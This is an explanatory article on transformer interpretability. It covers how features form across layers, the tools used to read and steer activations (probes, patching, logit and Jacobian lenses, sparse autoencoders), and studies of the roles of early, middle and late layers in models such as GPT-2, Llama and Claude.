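# How features form across the layers of a transformer, and at which layers interventions work

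## Layers, the residual stream and the tools for reading and changing it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar processing stages called layers. A model with a few billion parameters typically has 25 to 50 layers. Each layer updates a set of internal vectors, called activations, and the vectors from the last layer determine which piece is likely to come next.

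Researchers read these vectors, for example by training a classifier to tell from the activations whether a statement is true. They also change them while the model runs, for example to make its answers more cheerful or to make it refuse fewer requests. The choice of layer matters for both, because different kinds of information appear at different depths and the best layer for reading a concept is often not the best one for changing it. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with up to about ten billion parameters.

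### From a sentence to a prediction

Given the sentence "The river rose over the bank", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each of the six words is one token. The embedding, a lookup table learned in training, then assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, $d$ is 2,304. At this stage the vector at "bank" reflects only the token, so it would be the same in a sentence about a loan. In older models such as GPT-2, it also reflects the token's position in the text.

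The vectors now pass through the layers. A layer, also called a transformer block, does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, counted from the input. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all layers exchange information through it. Writing the update out for every layer up to $\ell$ gives a plain sum:

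$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \mathrm{block}_k(h_{k-1})$$

What a layer adds to the residual stream therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this to clear space for other information. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 also stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it, and the later layers compute their updates from the altered sum.

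Inside a block there are usually two steps, attention and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, write them as

$$b_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = b_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(b_\ell))$$

where LN stands for normalisation. Some models run the two steps in parallel on the same input.

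Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side. For each position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, based on how well a "query" vector at $i$ matches a "key" vector at $j$. It then adds a weighted mixture to the stream at $i$:

$$\Delta h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

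The matrix $W_V$ determines what information is taken from each position, and $W_O$ determines how it is added to the stream at $i$. A head that puts a large weight on "river" can therefore bring information about water to the position of "bank". In a decoder-only transformer, the kind behind most chat models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "She walked to the bank and looked at the river", no layer can use "river" to resolve the meaning of "bank" at the position of "bank", because "river" comes later. A description of where a concept forms must therefore specify the token position as well as the layer.

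The MLP applies the same function to each position separately:

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Because the function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, the MLP can respond to combinations of features. Once attention has put information about the river and the word "bank" into one vector, an MLP can turn the pair into a representation of a riverbank. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a similar division of labour, in which attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

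Normalisation rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size before each of the two steps, leaving the stream itself unchanged. Analysts often omit it from their equations because, for a fixed input, it is close to a linear map with one scaling factor. It still matters for interventions, because the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to that of the stream vector.

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

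$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)$$

The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which in Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 entries. Another function turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the next token from the scores at the position of "bank", the last token so far.

Because models differ in their number of layers, comparisons between them use relative depth, $\ell / L$. For example, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports measurements at a relative depth of 87.5%, which is layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 42 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Two models do not necessarily perform the same computations at the same relative depth. Some authors also number layers from zero, so a one-layer difference between two studies may only reflect notation.

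### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations represent. Definitions vary in strictness. Barez and colleagues call a structure in the activations a feature only if it predicts a concept and causally affects the associated behaviour. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to anything researchers try to measure in the activations or manipulate through them. The broader definition is more practical for comparing layers because it does not require the model to use the feature.

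Some features need no context. Whether a token is the word *bank* does not depend on the words around it, and $h_0$ already contains this information. Whether a passage is about a riverbank is a high-level concept because it depends on what several words mean together, and it can be true of a passage in which "bank" never occurs. Sentiment is also a high-level concept. For example, a review that says "I could happily have slept through this film" is negative despite the word "happily". A model needs layers to combine information from several positions before its activations can represent such concepts. The boundary is gradual, though. The single word "dreadful" makes an unfavourable review likely, so a crude version of sentiment is available from the tokens alone.

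How does a vector of a few thousand numbers represent a concept? The usual answer is that each feature corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations. The projection $\phi^\top h$ then measures how strongly the feature is active, adding a multiple of $\phi$ makes it stronger, and the whole activation is roughly a weighted sum:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Models may well represent far more features than the stream has dimensions, an idea known as superposition. If they do, the features' directions can be only approximately perpendicular, so a measurement along one also picks up a little of the others.

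This picture is the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is that all features are directions, and the weak version is that some are. The strong version has known exceptions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which are two-dimensional, so no single direction can capture them. The weekdays may not form a continuous circle, however. According to Gupta and colleagues, they behave like seven separate states placed around a ring, with nothing meaningful in between.

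The weak version has the opposite problem, because hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They also point out that the mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, whereas researchers often probe and steer in the middle of the network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a direction can also drift from layer to layer, so it may not keep its meaning. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and most of the methods below depend on it to some degree.

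### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the activations of one layer to predict a label. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top h_\ell + b)$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ while the language model itself stays fixed. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and compare their accuracy on new examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method as a way to study the role of individual layers. The score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses, and a good score leaves open whether the model uses the information. Models can also encode a property incidentally, without needing it for their task, according to *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020).

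A difference-of-means vector requires no training. The researcher runs the model on examples with the concept and on examples without it, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts:

$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{with}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{without}}$$

Any other average difference between the two groups, such as topic or length, also ends up in $v_\ell$, so the examples need careful matching. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that $v_\ell$ is a displacement between activations, whereas the probe's $w$ is a rule for measuring them, although both are lists of $d$ numbers. Stretching an axis of the activation space to twice its length doubles the displacement along that axis, but the probe's weight on it must halve to give the same reading. A good probe direction is therefore not necessarily a good direction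 to push activations along.

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream during the model's run:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + a\,v$$

The number $a$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. The vector $v$ can come from a difference of means or from another method. The researcher also chooses the token positions at which to add it. Because activations differ in length between layers and models, the same $a$ may be large in one place and negligible in another. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore scale the vector to the average length of the activations at the given layer. A related intervention removes a direction by subtracting the activation's projection onto it, so the length of $v$ has no effect.

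In activation patching the replacement comes from a real run of the model. One runs the model on a source text, such as "The film was wonderful", and stores an activation. One then runs it on a base text, "The film was dreadful", puts the stored activation in the corresponding place and lets the model continue. If the output shifts towards that of the source text, the activation at that layer and position carries information that affects the result. Researchers can also restrict the swap to a few directions:

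$$h \leftarrow (I - P)\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}$$

where $P$ projects onto the chosen directions and $I$ is the identity matrix, so that the rest of the base activation stays as it was.

The logit lens applies the model's last step early. It exploits the fact that the stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so that $W_U$ fits any of them:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

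The scores show which tokens already rank highest at layer $\ell$. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published the method in 2020, and it needs no training or labels. It applies the last layer's normalisation to vectors from earlier layers, which creates a mismatch. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. A concept that does not appear in the logit lens may still be in the activations in another form. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, calls such a concept present but not output-aligned.

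A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what to look for. It is a second, small network that encodes an activation as a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A standard sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$ gives its strength. Researchers inspect the texts that activate a direction to name it, and they can use the direction for steering. A sparse autoencoder usually describes only the layer it was trained on.

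### Five properties of a concept at a layer

Because these tools measure different things, the claim that a model "represents sentiment at layer 15" is ambiguous. Lee and colleagues separate two meanings, that one can decode a feature from a layer and that the model's later computation uses it. Billa's distinction adds alignment with the output. For sentiment in a film review, there are five properties to tell apart:

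- Sentiment is *present* at a layer if some method, however complex, could recover from the activations there whether the reviewer liked the film.
- It is *linearly readable* if a linear probe on that layer can sort new reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones.
- It is *output-aligned* if the activations already point towards the tokens that would express it, so that the logit lens ranks "great" above "awful" when the review is favourable.
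- The model *uses* it at that layer if the model's own verdict on the film depends on that part of the activations, so that patching in the sentiment of an unfavourable review changes the verdict.
- It is *steerable* if adding a sentiment vector at that layer makes the model write more warmly or more harshly about the film while the text stays fluent and on topic.

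## What early, middle and late layers do

Whether a concept is readable or steerable at a given layer depends partly on that layer's general role in processing text. Two studies, one of GPT-2 and other small open-weight models in 2024 and one of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026, propose roughly the same sequence of roles. The first layers combine a token with its immediate neighbours, the middle layers hold more abstract content, and the last layers determine which token comes next. But the studies place the boundaries differently, and a third study raises the question of whether models compute much that is new in their second half.

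### Deleting and swapping layers

One way to find out what a layer contributes is to run the model without it, so that layer $\ell+1$ receives $h_{\ell-1}$ instead of $h_\ell$. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did this for each layer in turn in four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion). In a separate experiment, they swapped two adjacent layers, so that layer $\ell+1$ ran before layer $\ell$. They ran the altered models on a corpus of one million tokens and compared the predictions with those of the intact models. Their main measures were the share of positions at which the top-ranked next token stayed the same and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

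The altered models retained 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were less affected. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, both layers still add their updates but compute them from slightly different inputs. The small effect therefore suggests that the order of some operations hardly matters.

The first layer was the main exception. When it was removed or swapped with the second, the models spread their probability over many tokens and became useless as predictors. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters. Their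 experiments could not separate the two explanations.

These experiments don't show that the middle layers do little. They disturbed one place at a time, and neighbouring layers may do overlapping work. Lad and colleagues compare the model to an ensemble of many shallower networks, in which losing one member rarely changes the result. Their figures are also averages over all kinds of tokens, which can hide greater damage to a particular kind. For example, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) notes that Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers without a significant loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but not without a significant loss in mathematics.

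### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference to explain why the layers at either end are fragile and the middle layers are not. They looked for signs of these stages in eleven models, the eight above and three from Microsoft's Phi family.

The tokenizer often splits a rare word or a name into several tokens. In the first stage, detokenization, the model combines these tokens into a representation of the whole. If early layers do this, their attention heads should attend heavily to nearby tokens, and the share of attention on the five preceding tokens is indeed highest in the early layers. Attention outputs are also larger relative to MLP outputs there than in later layers. In Pythia-2.8B, Lad and colleagues found a head in layer 2 that carries information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token. The head did not show this pattern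 in sequences that did not end in such a word.

The first layer seems to act as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, where attention and MLP run in parallel, the first MLP receives only the current token, so it acts as a second lookup table. All later layers were trained on inputs that include its output, which would explain why removing the first layer does so much damage.

In the next stage, feature engineering, the layers build up features of the context, moving from syntax towards meaning. Representations of sentiment or truth would form here. Probing accuracy rises steeply, and patching and steering experiments on sentiment and truth have their largest effects, while the logit lens shows almost no progress towards the final prediction. Lad and colleagues ran only the logit lens measurements themselves and took the other results from earlier studies, so this stage has the most indirect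 support, even though it matters most for high-level concepts.

From about the middle onwards, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token, a stage called prediction ensembling. The evidence comes from individual neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives its effect on every token's score. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. In all eleven models, prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, are most frequent at about 85% of the depth and then become less common. As their number grows, the logit lens output begins to approach the model's final output.

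Lad and colleagues call this ensembling because the neurons work best together. They trained probes on 32 such neurons to predict whether a text continues with "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons were more accurate than any probe on a single neuron, and some exceeded the model's average accuracy.

In the last layers, a stage called residual sharpening, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs make their largest additions to the residual stream. Lad and colleagues propose that these layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the confidence of the prediction. In some Pythia models, the logit-lens prediction becomes less certain again at the very end, possibly because the final layers reduce overconfidence.

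Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy, and several stages can run at once in the same layer. The stages also describe averages, so a particular kind of token, such as the last token of a name about which the model must retrieve facts, may be processed differently. The age and size of the models also limit the findings. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

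### The Jacobian lens

The claim that feature engineering makes no progress towards a prediction depends on the logit lens, which can miss content that the middle layers encode in another form. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for this. Its experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default, with key results checked on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

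Suppose one adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The disturbance passes through the remaining layers and changes the last residual-stream vector at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. As long as $\delta$ is small, the change is proportional to it:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a $d \times d$ matrix that gives how much each coordinate of the final vector changes per unit change in each coordinate at layer $\ell$. Multiplying these changes by the unembedding $W_U$ converts them into changes in the token scores.

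A Jacobian from a single text mixes two things, the model's general tendency to put a piece of content into words and the use that this one text makes of it. Information about a river might raise the score of "bank" in one sentence and of "drowned" in another. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

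This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ in place of running the remaining layers, and then apply the model's usual last step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The highest-ranked tokens are the ones that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over contexts. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, so researchers can also steer with it or remove it from the residual stream.

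The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$. Differentiating the sum formula for the residual stream at a single position shows when this is a fair approximation:

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{block}_k(h_{k-1})}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The logit lens keeps $I$ and drops the sum. Near the end of the model, the sum has only a few terms, and the two lenses agree closely. In earlier layers, the sum has many terms, and the logit lens becomes hard to read.

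The other difference is that the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited reviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind illustrates why this helps. After the words "Michael Jordan", a model has already retrieved "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear somewhat later. Nanda notes that in Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons, versions of the lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

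The tuned lens learns its corrections by matching the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps. According to Nanda, this should be expected of a regression, because it also picks up concepts that tend to follow from the current one. The Jacobian instead measures the effect of a change too small to set off further processing.

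Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", where nothing in the text concerned numbers, the lens ranked *arithmetic* and *math* highest at first, then *nine* in later layers, and *seven* later still. In the last layers, it ranked the rest of the word highest.

### Three bands of layers in Claude

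Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so "L38" means 38% of the way through the model, not the thirty-eighth layer.

Gurnee and colleagues compared layers by how the token directions of the Jacobian lens lie relative to one another. Two layers count as similar if the same pairs of tokens have similar directions in both. The model divided into an early block of roughly a third of the layers, a long middle block and a short late block, which they call the sensory, workspace and motor layers. They add that the change is more gradual in some models, that the middle block sometimes contains smaller blocks, and that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

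Four further statistics locate the edges:

- The accuracy of the lens as a predictor of the next token is near zero in most early layers, rises slowly through the middle band and jumps in the last few layers. The jump marks the start of the motor layers.
- Excess kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. It is about zero for scores that follow a bell curve, as random noise would. In Sonnet 4.5 it stays near zero for the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls again near the end.
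- Autocorrelation measures whether the same token stays on top at neighbouring positions, compared with shuffled positions. High values point to content that belongs to a passage and not to one word. They occur only in the middle band.
- Effective dimensionality is the share of the stream's dimensions that one needs to account for most of the variation among the token directions. In early layers the directions crowd into a small subspace. At the onset of the middle band they fan out, and they do so again, less strongly, at its end.

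All four indicate a band from about L38 to about L92. Gurnee and colleagues describe the onset as about a third of the way through, but L38 is slightly later.

The statistics all come from the same lens, so they are not independent. Dimensionality and the division into blocks depend only on the matrices $W_U J_\ell$, not on the model's activations. If the early token directions crowd together because the averaged Jacobian is a poor guide that far from the output, the activations there could still contain more than the lens can separate.

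The lens also covers only a small part of the residual stream. At a typical position in the middle band, about 25 token directions are active at once, which together account for less than 10% of the variance of the activations. Judging by sparse autoencoders, much of the rest is low-level information about syntax and bookkeeping. The three bands therefore describe content that the model could readily put into words, and other information may change differently across the layers.

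Removing a concept's direction also has different effects in the early and late parts of the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that imply a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one condition the model had to name the implied country, and in the other it had to name a different one. The researchers then removed the concept's direction, represented by a single token's direction at each layer, from part of the band. Removing it from the late part made the model less likely to produce the implied word in both conditions. Removing it from the early part barely affected naming, but the model failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache, who describe the experiment, give the early part as layers 9 to 13. These numbers evidently count the 25 sampled layers and correspond to roughly 38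 to 54% of the depth.

### What happens to an ambiguous input

Because the lens might have produced the onset at L38 by itself, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at the same depth by other means. They took sixteen pairs of country names and forty sentences with a gap for one, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Into the gap they put neither name but a mixture of the two embeddings:

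$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

The model receives country B at $\alpha = 0$, country A at $\alpha = 1$, and an input that matches no token in the vocabulary at values in between. As $\alpha$ was increased from 0 to 1 in steps, the residual stream at that position was recorded in every layer.

They then measured where each activation lies on the line between the two unmixed cases. Written as a formula, the measure is

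$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha) - h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

By construction, $s_\ell$ equals 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, so only its values for mixed inputs are informative. In the early layers, $s_\ell$ rises smoothly and roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so an input that is 40% A gives an activation about 40% of the way from B to A. From L38 on, the activation stays near one end of the line until $\alpha$ passes a threshold, then switches abruptly to the other. The switch is about equally sharp in all later layers.

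The Jacobian lens gives consistent results. In the first layers, neither country ranks high. A few layers later, the lens shows the country for unmixed inputs but not for ambiguous ones. By L38, one of the two names ranks high even for the most ambiguous mixtures. Which name ranks high depends on the sentence, and across sentences the activations form two clusters with few in between.

This is the best evidence that something in the model itself changes at about 38% of the depth, because $s_\ell$ does not involve the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak and colleagues, who interpolated between inputs in a similar way and found stable regions with sharp boundaries in middle layers. However, the $s_\ell$ experiment concerns the identity of a single token, which is present from the embedding onwards, and it uses inputs that never occur in ordinary text. It shows at what depth the activations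 settle on one of two readings, but not at what depth a concept such as sentiment, which the model must assemble from many words, first becomes available.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the experiment, objected that a first draft did not establish an abrupt, all-or-none transition, and proposed presenting inputs of graded strength. In a later note, they accept that the ambiguous inputs show a quick change of this kind, but still say the effect "remains to be fully demonstrated". They would also like a test with images of varying contrast and evidence that two contents compete for limited capacity.

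### Doubts about the bands

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why the lens finds so little in the first third of the model. The early layers may hold no content that the model could put into words, because such content takes several layers to form, or they may hold it in a form that the lens fails to read. The averaged Jacobian treats everything between layer $\ell$ and the output as one linear map, and for an early layer that is most of the network. The ambiguous-input experiment is evidence for a real change at the onset, but the lens may also miss content in earlier layers.

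The lens also has only one direction for each token, so it can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. More diffuse concepts may not appear at all, even if the model represents them as one direction. This is a serious gap for research on emotion or truthfulness, because the direction for the token "true" may not match the model's representation of truth. Gurnee and colleagues also found readouts in the middle band that they could not interpret. They acknowledge that they placed the upper edge of the band after the fact and have no principled definition of the difference between workspace and motor content.

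Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the lens from 25 texts of 128 tokens each. The original work used a thousand texts, but its tests showed that ten work almost as well. Comparing the layers again produced blocks, but less clean ones. Nanda counts four or five bands, with the middle one split into two or three that overlap. He accepts the central claim that the model keeps intermediate results in a common format that many parts of the network can read and write. He is not convinced of all the structural details, including the layer bands, and suspects that some will not carry over from one model to another. On the present evidence, the broad order from local to abstract to output-related content is better supported than the number of bands or the figure of 38%.

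### New features or a refined prediction?

Csordás and colleagues doubt that models keep building features well past the middle layers, a possibility both accounts leave open. They studied the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models.

The size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream stays fairly constant in the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and grows again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream's norm grows as updates accumulate, which makes an update of the same size smaller relative to the stream. But that gradual growth alone would be unlikely to produce a sudden drop.

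The direction of the updates changes at the same depth. An update that points the same way as the stream strengthens its existing content, one that points the opposite way erases some of it, and one at right angles adds something new. After a short phase of strengthening near the input, most updates in the first half erase, and from the middle on they strengthen. Csordás and colleagues warn that this reading is rough, because the stream holds many overlapping features and an update can erase one while writing another.

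A layer-skipping experiment goes further, since it tests whether later layers depend on earlier ones. Let $u_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ be the update of layer $\ell$ in a normal run and $\bar u_\ell$ its update when the model skips some earlier layer $s$. The dependence of layer $\ell$ on layer $s$ is then

$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell - \bar u_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}$$

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later updates little but affected the output about as much, so the late layers are necessary but hardly build on one another. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions, layers in the second half had almost no effect on the positions that followed, apart from a few at the very top. Later tokens therefore make little use of what the late layers compute.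 The logit lens starts to converge on the final prediction at the same depth, so they conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

Csordás and colleagues found no tendency for harder problems to engage later layers in MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, or in MQuAKE, whose questions require different numbers of factual steps. Such a tendency would be expected if models used depth to chain steps together. They also trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. This also partly justifies comparing models by relative depth, as in the following table.

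| Relative depth | What changes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Deleting or swapping it ruins the predictions (Lad and colleagues) | GPT-2, Pythia |
| About 38% | Lens readouts become meaningful, and ambiguous inputs settle on one reading (Gurnee and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| About 50% | Prediction neurons appear (Lad and colleagues) | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi |
| About 50% | Updates shrink, strengthen existing content and stop affecting later positions (Csordás and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B |
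| About 85% | Prediction neurons are most frequent (Lad and colleagues) | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi |
| About 92% | Lens readouts switch to the next token (Gurnee and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The change at the midpoint appears in older and newer open-weight models and in several kinds of measurement, but Claude's middle band spans the midpoint without a similar change. This difference may come partly from the measurement methods. The Jacobian lens averages over effects on all later positions, so it shows gradual refinement of the next token less clearly than the logit lens does.

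The results on arithmetic are harder to reconcile. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and tracked the three results 21, 42 and 49 through the layers at the last position. All three were absent for the first third of the model. They separated at about 71% of the depth, with 21 reaching the top rank first, 42 reaching it roughly 8% of the depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the values mattered at those depths. On this evidence, Opus 4.5 builds one result on another well into its second half, but Csordás and colleagues could not find this in Llama.

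In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, researchers erased the information at one token position from a given layer onwards. In a simple calculation, erasing a number affected the result if the erasure began before about the middle of the model, but had hardly any effect if it began later. This was true even of numbers needed only for later steps. However, the test shows only how long other positions still need to read a number from its original position. The model could still carry out further steps in later layers at the position where the answer appears. The layer-skipping result largely addresses this limitation for Llama 3.1 70B, because it also covers the current position and still shows little dependence between late layers.

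The models may therefore differ. A stronger model can carry out more steps before it writes a token, so it may be more likely to use its later layers for them. The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. The arithmetic experiment failed on Qwen, and Nanda thinks the reason could be either a mistake in the set-up or a weaker model. In questions with two factual steps, swapping the intermediate fact worked less well than swapping the answer directly, perhaps because the questions were too easy to require two steps. Running the layer-skipping test and the Jacobian lens on the same model, with increasingly long calculations, would help show whether the models differ.

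Studies agree more about how information moves between positions. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small group of attention heads that copy the content of the lens from one position to the next unusually strongly and accurately. These heads are concentrated in the first half of the middle band, at roughly 38 to 65% of the depth. Switching them off removed a third of the 25 top-ranked tokens in the most affected layers, compared with 14% for randomly chosen heads, but changed the predicted next token at only 5% of positions. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that later tokens draw mostly on the first half of the network. A concept that should influence the rest of a text, such as the tone of a reply, therefore has to be present by about the middle layers for later positions to retrieve it. If it appears only near the output, it mainly affects the token that the model is about to produce.

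## How one concept takes shape and changes from layer to layer

The stages and bands of the previous section are averages over many features, and a single feature may not follow them. To find out where sentiment forms, for example, researchers have to track sentiment itself through the layers. This is hard because most tools work on one layer at a time, and the same concept may lie along a different direction five layers later.

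### What can happen between two layers

Suppose the residual stream contains a feature with direction $\phi$ and strength $\alpha$. Four basic things can happen to it at the next layer:

- The layer *passes the feature on*. The update contains nothing along $\phi$, and the next layer receives $\alpha\phi$ as before.
- The direction *rotates*. Whenever the feature is active, the update adds some of another direction $\psi$, so the concept now lies along $\alpha\phi + \beta\psi$.
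- The layer *builds a new feature* from others. An MLP that receives "not" and "enjoyable" in one vector can add a direction for an unfavourable opinion that the stream did not contain before.
- The layer *drops the feature* by adding roughly $-\alpha\phi$.

A feature can also fade without any layer subtracting it, because its share of the stream shrinks as the stream grows. There is no sharp boundary between the cases. If $\beta$ is small, the feature has hardly changed, and if $\beta$ is much larger than $\alpha$, we might as well call it new.

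### Matching features between dictionaries

When each layer has its own sparse autoencoder, feature 512 at layer 10 has nothing to do with feature 512 at layer 11, because each training run numbers its features arbitrarily. One way to match features across layers is to check which ones are active on the same tokens, but this takes a lot of data. The alternative is to compare the autoencoders' weights directly.

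Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compared the decoder columns, which give the features' directions. If all columns have length 1, the dot product of two columns is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The method uses four dictionaries per layer, trained on the layer's input ($R$), the output of attention ($A$), the output of the MLP ($M$) and the layer's output. For a feature with direction $f$ in the layer's output, it finds the most similar column $d_k$ in each of the other three:

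$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, A, M\}$$

The three scores suggest where the feature came from:

| Similarity to the layer's input | Similarity to attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Passed on from the previous layer |
| High | High | Existed before, and this layer changed it |
| Low | High | New, created by this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

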